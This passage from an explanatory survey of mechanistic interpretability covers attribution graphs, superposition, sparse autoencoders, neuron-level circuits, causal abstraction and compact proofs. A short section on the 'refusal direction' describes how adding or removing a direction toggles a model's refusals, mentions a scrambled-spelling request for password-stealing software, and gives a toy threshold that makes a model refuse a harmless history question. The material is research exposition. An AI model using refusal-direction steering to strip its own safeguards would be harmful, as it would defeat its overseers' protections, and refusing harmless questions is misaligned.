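An attention head can have unrelated functions in different texts, so some researchers trace computations through features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which produced the attribution graphs that revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

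They begin by training a replacement for the model's MLPs. It has up to 30 million features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Training minimises

$$\sum_{l}\lVert \hat{y}^{(l)} - y^{(l)}\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

where $y^{(l)}$ is the real MLP output at layer $l$ and $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ is the replacement's version. The penalty keeps nearly all the features inactive at any one time. In Haiku, about 235 are active on an average token.

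The replacement isn't a very close copy. In a smaller test model, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns at whatever the original model computed. The output then matches exactly, and the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ becomes a simple product:

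$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

If a Texas feature has activation 3 and its weight to a feature for saying "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. Software removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. The researchers then label and group the remaining nodes by hand.

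Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could produce this answer from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

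The graph describes the replacement model, so the team checked it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce California's capital.

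Some checks of this kind are uninformative because the method of intervention guarantees that some effects on early features will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Across many prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers.

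Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those successes capture only a small part of what the model does. One cause of failure is that the method treats attention patterns as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", a graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. For the same reason, the method would explain little about the GPT-2 circuit, most of which controls where other heads attend.

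Other researchers can now repeat this kind of work on open models with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), free software that makes a graph from a single prompt for models with up to 14 billion weights.

### From relevance to role

Hu and colleagues set out five principles for moving from results like these to a mechanism. They add that every step depends on how researchers measure.

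1. Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. A clear result about heads doesn't show that the computation is organised by head, so researchers should also look at smaller parts and larger patterns.
2. Distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs.
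4. Distinguish the roles of parts from their organisation, meaning how each depends on the others.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the original choice of part.

The finches show why the third principle matters. Nif was causally relevant to the song, but its role wasn't to generate the song. To identify a component's role, researchers need an experiment in which rival accounts of that role predict different results. Ablating a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 would show only that the head helps, but changing the repeated name and its position separately showed what information the head passes on.

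For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make after a delay. Activity in a frontal area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. Apparently, each side could hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown this, just as ablating only the name movers could not show what the backups do.

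The fifth principle may favour a more abstract description. According to Hu and colleagues, studies of models at different sizes and stages of training found that the algorithm in a circuit stayed fairly constant while the heads that carried it out changed. If so, many models may use the method of eliminating the repeated name, even if their heads differ from the 26 listed for GPT-2 small.

### The refusal direction

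By these standards, the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is a well-tested part of an incomplete explanation. Adding or removing it changes whether a model refuses, so it is causally relevant. Its role is less clear, because models represent harmfulness along a separate direction, and adding any of several other directions produces refusal about as effectively.

The organisation is even less clear. Patching a single attention head almost never reverses a natural refusal, but this finding is hard to interpret because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the one that was changed. A head could therefore matter a great deal even if patching it alone does not reverse the refusal.

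Attribution graphs offer some evidence about what happens earlier. Ameisen and colleagues report that in Haiku, features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But when they gave the model a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, and they couldn't trace what had activated its refusal features.

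## Should a mechanism be described in neurons or in larger patterns?

Wang and colleagues used attention heads to explain how GPT-2 picks a name, while Lindsey and colleagues used features from a replacement network to explain Haiku's answers. Describing a mechanism in individual neurons is also attractive, because each neuron's activation is a number that the network actually computes. Until recently, though, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were too muddled to study one at a time. Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain cells for much longer.

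### Single cells and populations

Horace Barlow argued in 1972 that perception depends on a fairly small number of active cells, each highly selective for something in the world. The best-known example of such a cell came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One cell fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people, animals or buildings. The cell also turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star. Because a patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, nobody knows what else would have activated it.

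Other cells are much less selective. A typical cell in a monkey's motor cortex fires most when the arm moves in one direction, and less the further a movement departs from it. Its firing rate alone is ambiguous, since movements 30 degrees to either side of the preferred direction produce the same rate. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues predicted movements accurately by adding up the cells' preferences:

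$$\vec{P} = \sum_i (r_i - \bar r_i)\,\vec{c}_i$$

Here $\vec{c}_i$ is the direction that cell $i$ prefers, $r_i$ is its firing rate and $\bar r_i$ is its average rate. This is a population code, in which a pattern across many cells carries the information.

Each of Georgopoulos's cells had a preference that an observer could name. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that a population can carry information even when its cells lack such preferences. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects for one of two tasks. Many cells responded to particular combinations of object and task. The team removed simple selectivity for the task from the data, so that no cell fired more on average in one task than in the other, and could still decode the task from the population.

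Two imaginary cells show how this is possible. One fires for a cat in task 1 and a dog in task 2, and the other fires for a cat in either task. Neither cell alone reveals the task. But if both fire or neither does, it must be task 1, and if only one fires, task 2. A researcher who tested cells one at a time would conclude that the area had no information about the task.

When the monkeys made mistakes, the responses to combinations weakened, although a decoder could still identify the objects. This suggests that the monkeys relied on the combinations, but only an intervention could confirm it.

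### More features than neurons

In artificial networks, the main reason for doubting single neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. If each feature has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $f_i$, the activation is

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

and a later layer can read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ lies along $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

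The last term is interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active with strength 1, their readings drop to 0.5 each, so the arrangement works as long as features are rarely active together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that tiny networks learn to pack features in this way when each feature is rarely active. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

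A single neuron in such a network would be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to many unrelated features. A 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model seemed to support this. A rater scored neurons, on a scale up to 14, by how well they could be explained, and the median neuron scored 0.

### Dictionaries of features

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

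$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A common version trains both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The second term is a sparsity penalty, like the one used to train Haiku's replacement network. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so it matters whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same features.

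Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others were similar to existing features and helped only when they replaced those features. But the larger dictionaries weren't lists of basic parts. When the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

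The training objective favors such compounds. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions and a blue square activates both with strength 1. Two separate features add $1+1=2$ to the penalty. One "blue square" feature pointing between them reproduces the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.4$, so it adds only 1.4. A dictionary with spare features will tend to include this compound, whether or not the network treats blue squares as a unit. Leask and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a single correct set of parts, and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the purpose.

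Features also make circuits harder to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. An exact account of how one feature affects another may have to include all of those neurons.

### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons. An MLP computes

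$$m = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers, the same for every prompt. Previous work had treated the entries of the output $m$ as the neurons, although each entry mixes contributions from all of them. Using the activations $a_i$ instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Their main test was grammatical. After "The parents", the model Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The team scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by an estimate of how much each unit of change affects the answer. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit $C$ and tested it on new sentences in the original model $M$:

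$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{F(M\setminus C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and $F(\varnothing)$ is its value when every neuron is mean-ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, because it can do the task alone, and 0 for completeness, because the remaining neurons can't do the task without it. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores. Llama has roughly 460,000 neurons, and the team counted a neuron once for each word at which it mattered.

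This task is narrow, with sentences from four templates, but Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment on state capitals. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer. So at least some circuits can be described in neurons, without the errors that a replacement network introduces.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one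 regards as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories about other voyages.

According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one thing and expanded to related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

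A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts because researchers have studied what activates it and not what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) describes a Llama neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

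Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In this case the fact is spread over many neurons and the individual neurons are also interpretable, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

### Cats and cars

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and other OpenAI researchers presented it in 2020. They rejected the idea that it was detecting something cats and cars have in common, because images generated to activate it seemed to show eyes, whiskers and shiny bonnets.

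According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. If so, the researchers had been using the wrong labels, much as the linear probes on Othello-GPT failed until someone relabelled the discs "mine" and "theirs".

But the new label, like any interpretation made after the fact, still has to make successful predictions. If it is correct, a V without a cat or a car should activate the neuron, and a cat in a pose that hides the V should not.

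Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector appeared to feed into a set of dog neurons. In 2020 the researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition in real networks, but doesn't rule it out.

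### What the critics say

*Media Monitor* reports several objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

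Goodfire published more evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text will seldom resemble the description. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. These results give the claim some support for this model, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

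They also found that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This model is a mixture of experts, which divides many of its neurons into groups and sends each token to only a few of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of undivided models, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1.

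These figures are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits because Arora and colleagues looked for whatever makes the difference between "is" and "are", while inneratom-ai counted everything a model needs to predict ordinary text. A researcher with one precise question can ignore most of the network, but explaining everything behind a single word of output may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

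### From readable parts to a computation

Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent could both be right, because a readable neuron is only one part of a mechanism. Suppose that neuron $a$ detects weapons, neuron $b$ detects requests for instructions, and neuron $c$ promotes refusal:

$$c = \operatorname{ReLU}(a + b - t)$$

Let $a$ and $b$ each be 1 when active and 0 otherwise. If $t=1.5$, the model refuses only when someone asks for instructions involving weapons. If $t=0.5$, either a request for instructions or a mention of weapons is enough, so the model also refuses a history student's question about medieval swords. All three neurons have the same accurate labels in both cases, but the computations are different. To tell the computations apart, a researcher has to examine the connections or change $a$ and $b$ separately.

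The 2025 work on the Transformer Circuits Thread first found readable features and then described how they interact. Better labels for neurons help only with the first step, and they leave out the attention heads, which carry out most of the computation in the GPT-2 circuit. Elhage and colleagues compared the field's aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, a comparison that testingthewaters (2026) revisits in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. On that comparison, labelling the neurons is like giving the variables sensible names, and someone still has to work out what the program does.

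Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on describing models at different levels of abstraction and on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Such an investigation may not need to account for every neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering behaviour through neurons works about as well as using trained methods, so it may sometimes make little practical difference which parts researchers choose.

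Where the choice matters, an experiment can help to decide. Many neurons might contribute to a refusal direction. Researchers could change how much each neuron contributes while keeping the sum along the direction the same. If the model's refusals stayed the same across many such changes, the later layers would seem to depend on the total, and it would be better to include the direction in the explanation than the individual neurons. If refusals changed, a description that mentioned only the direction would be leaving out something that affects them.

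## How can the claim that a network follows an algorithm be stated and tested exactly?

An algorithm describes how a network's neurons work together, which accurate labels for the neurons don't. But claims about algorithms are often vague. The claim that a network "adds the first two numbers before the third" is hard to test until someone specifies which part of the network holds the first sum, and what the network would output if that part held a different sum.

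Causal abstraction is a formal relation that makes such claims exact. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed it for neural networks since about 2020, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general version. Let $N$ be the network and $A$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates activations in chosen parts of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under $\tau$ if

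$$\tau(N_i(x)) = A_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that $\tau$ can translate. In words, an experimenter who changes the network and translates the result must get the same answer as one who makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. The map can ignore some neurons, group others together and treat a range of activations as one value. The algorithm can therefore be much shorter than the network and still describe it exactly.

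### Swapping one sum for another

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, without making mistakes. Someone proposes that it first computes $S = a + b$, which a particular neuron holds, and then adds $c$. To test this, an experimenter:

1. runs the network on a base input, $(1, 2, 3)$, for which $S$ is 3 and the output is 6;
2. runs it on a source input, $(4, 5, 6)$, for which $S$ is 9, and saves the neuron's activation;
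3. runs it on the base input again, with the neuron set to the saved activation.

Replacing $S$ with 9 in the algorithm gives $9 + 3 = 12$. If the network also outputs 12, the proposal has passed one test. This test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an algorithm used to predict the result of each patch.

One successful swap is weak evidence that the neuron holds $a + b$, because other proposals predict the same output. If the neuron held $b + c$, the network would output $1 + 11 = 12$, and if it held $a + c$, the output would be $2 + 10 = 12$. Each source number is three higher than the base number it replaces, so replacing any two of them adds six. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the inputs $(1, 3, 5)$ and $(4, 5, 6)$ for the same example. With these inputs, the output would be 14 if the neuron held $a + b$, 12 if it held $b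 + c$, and 13 if it held $a + c$, so a single swap can distinguish the three proposals.

Researchers therefore try many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(b,s)\in T}\mathbb{1}\left[N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the set of base and source inputs, the subscript $s \to b$ means that the experimenter has put the source's value into the base run, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, putting in the source's value changes nothing, and the score only measures whether the network and the algorithm give the same answers without an intervention.

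A perfect score over every possible swap would establish the relation for that set of interventions. Geiger and colleagues check this for a small network they built by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. Three shapes in four positions give only 81 inputs, but a base and two sources can be combined in $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways. In larger networks, researchers have to test a sample of the swaps.

An algorithm can give the right answer every time and still fail. Another of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute

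$$y_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

and its output is half their sum. On $(3, 5)$ the neurons give 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues summarise the network as checking which number is larger and then outputting that number, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ holding the result of the check. But suppose an experimenter copies $y_1$ and $y_2$ from a run on $(9, 1)$, where they are 8 and 0. The check now favours the first number, so the algorithm outputs 3. The network outputs $(8 + 0 + 8)/2 = 8$, which isn't either of the numbers in the base input. Those two neurons carry the size of the difference, not just its direction. An algorithm that computes the difference and then takes half of the difference plus the sum would predict the 8.

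### Finding where a variable is

An algorithm may fail the test only because the experimenter looked for its variables in the wrong place. Testing every group of neurons is impossible in all but small networks, and a variable may not correspond to any group of neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

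$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. One might guess that $h_1$ holds $p$ and $h_2$ holds $q$. To test this, take the base $(0, 1)$ and replace $h_1$ with its value for $(1, 1)$, which is 0.60. If $h_1$ held $p$, both inputs would now count as 1 and the answer would be "true". But the total is only $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network answers "false".

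The two values are both there, but they lie along directions tilted by 20 degrees from the neurons. An experimenter can swap only the part of the activation along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

where $h_b$ is the base activation and $h_s$ the source activation. With $v = (0.94, 0.34)$, the swap turns $(-0.34, 0.94)$ into $(0.60, 1.28)$. The total is now 1.88 and the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts.

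Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It starts with a random rotation of the activations and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. It then performs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The search can miss a good rotation, so a low score doesn't prove that the variable is absent. Critics also question high scores, arguing that a flexible enough map could make almost any algorithm fit.

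Geiger and colleagues tried the search on two tasks and got perfect scores on both. In one, a network judged whether two pairs of items had the same relation (equal or unequal). The search found one place in the network for "the first pair is equal" and another for "the second pair is equal". In the other task, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search found a place that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies the other. But they could divide that place into two parts, each of which identified one of the words. The model seemed to be storing the two words together there, without having computed how they were related. They couldn't divide the variables in the equality task in this way. Even a perfect score can therefore leave it unclear how much of the computation the network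 has done by that point.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the non-profit Redwood Research, also tests proposed algorithms by swapping activations, but it makes swaps that should not change the output. If a neuron holds only $a + b$, replacing its activation on $(1, 2, 3)$ with its activation on $(2, 1, 8)$ should leave the network's output at 6, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. Parts that the proposal treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. The method makes all these replacements at once, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

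An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which activations are interchangeable, and never changes the algorithm's variables. But it tests the whole explanation at once, including the claim that nothing else matters.

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether the brackets in a sequence balance. The team thought that two attention heads checked whether the sequence started with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. They tested this together with more specific claims about how the heads get their information. The network kept 88 per cent of its performance when they added the details about the first two heads, 84 per cent when they added those about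 the third, and 72 per cent when they added both. More specific explanations allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

Next the team tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer language model, a simple version of this account preserved only 35 per cent of the performance. A revised version, which let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and included several extra routes for information, preserved 86 per cent.

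A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also give an explanation a higher score for leaving out components that suppress the right answer, as happened with the smaller version of the GPT-2 name circuit. One team member later wrote that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores.

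### Adding on a circle

The best-known algorithm recovered from a trained transformer performs addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours. For example, $100 + 50$ gives $150 - 113 = 37$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

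The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ is at the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Adding 113 turns the angle through $k$ complete circles and brings it back to where it was, so angles suit this kind of arithmetic. The network uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them it:

1. turns the inputs into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$;
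2. combines these in its attention heads and MLP to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, $w_k(a+b)$, which, with $\theta$ for $w_k a$ and $\phi$ for $w_k b$, are

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

3. compares the total with every possible answer $c$, using

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

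The comparison needs no further multiplication of activations. For any given answer, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers, which the output weights can contain. The score for each answer is then a weighted sum over the five frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

If $c$ is the right answer, $a + b - c$ is a multiple of 113 and every cosine is 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With five frequencies, a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on others. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

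The weights fit this account closely. Only six frequencies are noticeable in the weights that first represent the numbers, and the rest of the network uses five of them. The weights from the MLP to the output consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the size of those weights.

Nanda and colleagues then measured the MLP's activity along the ten directions that the output weights read. The cosines and sines of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in this activity. The formula for the logits explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed simple formulas in the cosines and sines of a single frequency.

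They also intervened on the network. When they replaced those 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss (the network's average error) rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give. The algorithm evidently accounts for nearly all of the network's performance, and what remains is mostly noise.

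This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the outputs alone, because the same algorithm accounts for the weights, the activations and the effects of interventions. A commenter on Redwood Research's post tested the account with causal scrubbing and reported that it held up quite well. However, the formulas are approximate, and they describe the outputs of most of the neurons better than they describe how those neurons carry out multiplication.

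The algorithm also helped to explain why the network got every training example right early on but only later, and quite suddenly, learned to answer new ones, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies. It began to rely on them after about 1,400 passes through the training data, and the circuit was in place by about 9,400. Accuracy on new examples improved suddenly after that, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who had watched only this accuracy would have missed most of the gradual change.

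Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for exact analysis, because mathematicians already knew the identities that the network uses. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, since not all of them have a known algorithm of this kind. Researchers disagree about whether every network trained on modular addition uses the same method.

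### The price of a proof

Nanda and colleagues' evidence is experimental, so some exceptions may have gone undetected. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to derive a mathematical guarantee from an explanation. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

These networks have a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53 per cent of the attention, and if the other numbers were 45, it would get over 99 per cent. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small only about once in 7,000 sequences.

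Running such a network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences gives its exact accuracy, even if we don't understand how it works. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's paths and check simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
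| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, whose actual accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The 34-million-step proof relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on mixtures of them. The proof checks those simpler sequences and assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

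The shorter proofs make more assumptions of this kind. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof must assume that the missing part does as much damage as possible. This is an ablation that replaces the part with the worst available value instead of zero or an average. It can also combine worst cases that never occur together. The refinement in the table avoids some of these combinations by using the fact that certain contributions hardly vary, which doubles the guarantee while keeping the proof roughly the same length.

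Small errors are the main obstacle. If a calculation contains 100 errors, each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that can't rule out that all the errors have the same sign must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrices that determine where the head attends. Simplifying the product of the matrices caused little error, but when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

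*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading any mechanistic explanation, since a good one should allow a short proof with a strong guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some support for this, as proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for networks that matched the simplified description more closely. But a guarantee may be weak because of the proof rather than the explanation, as the refinement shows. The team also learned nothing substantially new about the networks from the proofs.

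### Larger models

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens, so nobody could check them all. *Compact Proofs* dealt with one-layer networks that had no MLP, and extending its guarantees to a large model would require controlling errors from far more parts.

Interchange interventions are easier to extend, because they can test one variable at a time. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used an improved version of distributed alignment search on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it to say "yes" only if a price was between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. They compared four algorithms, all of which would answer every question correctly:

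- check whether the price is above the lower limit, then use the result to decide;
- check the price against each limit separately, then combine the results;
- find the midpoint between the limits and measure how far the price is from it;
- store the two limits together as a single interval, then compare the price with it.

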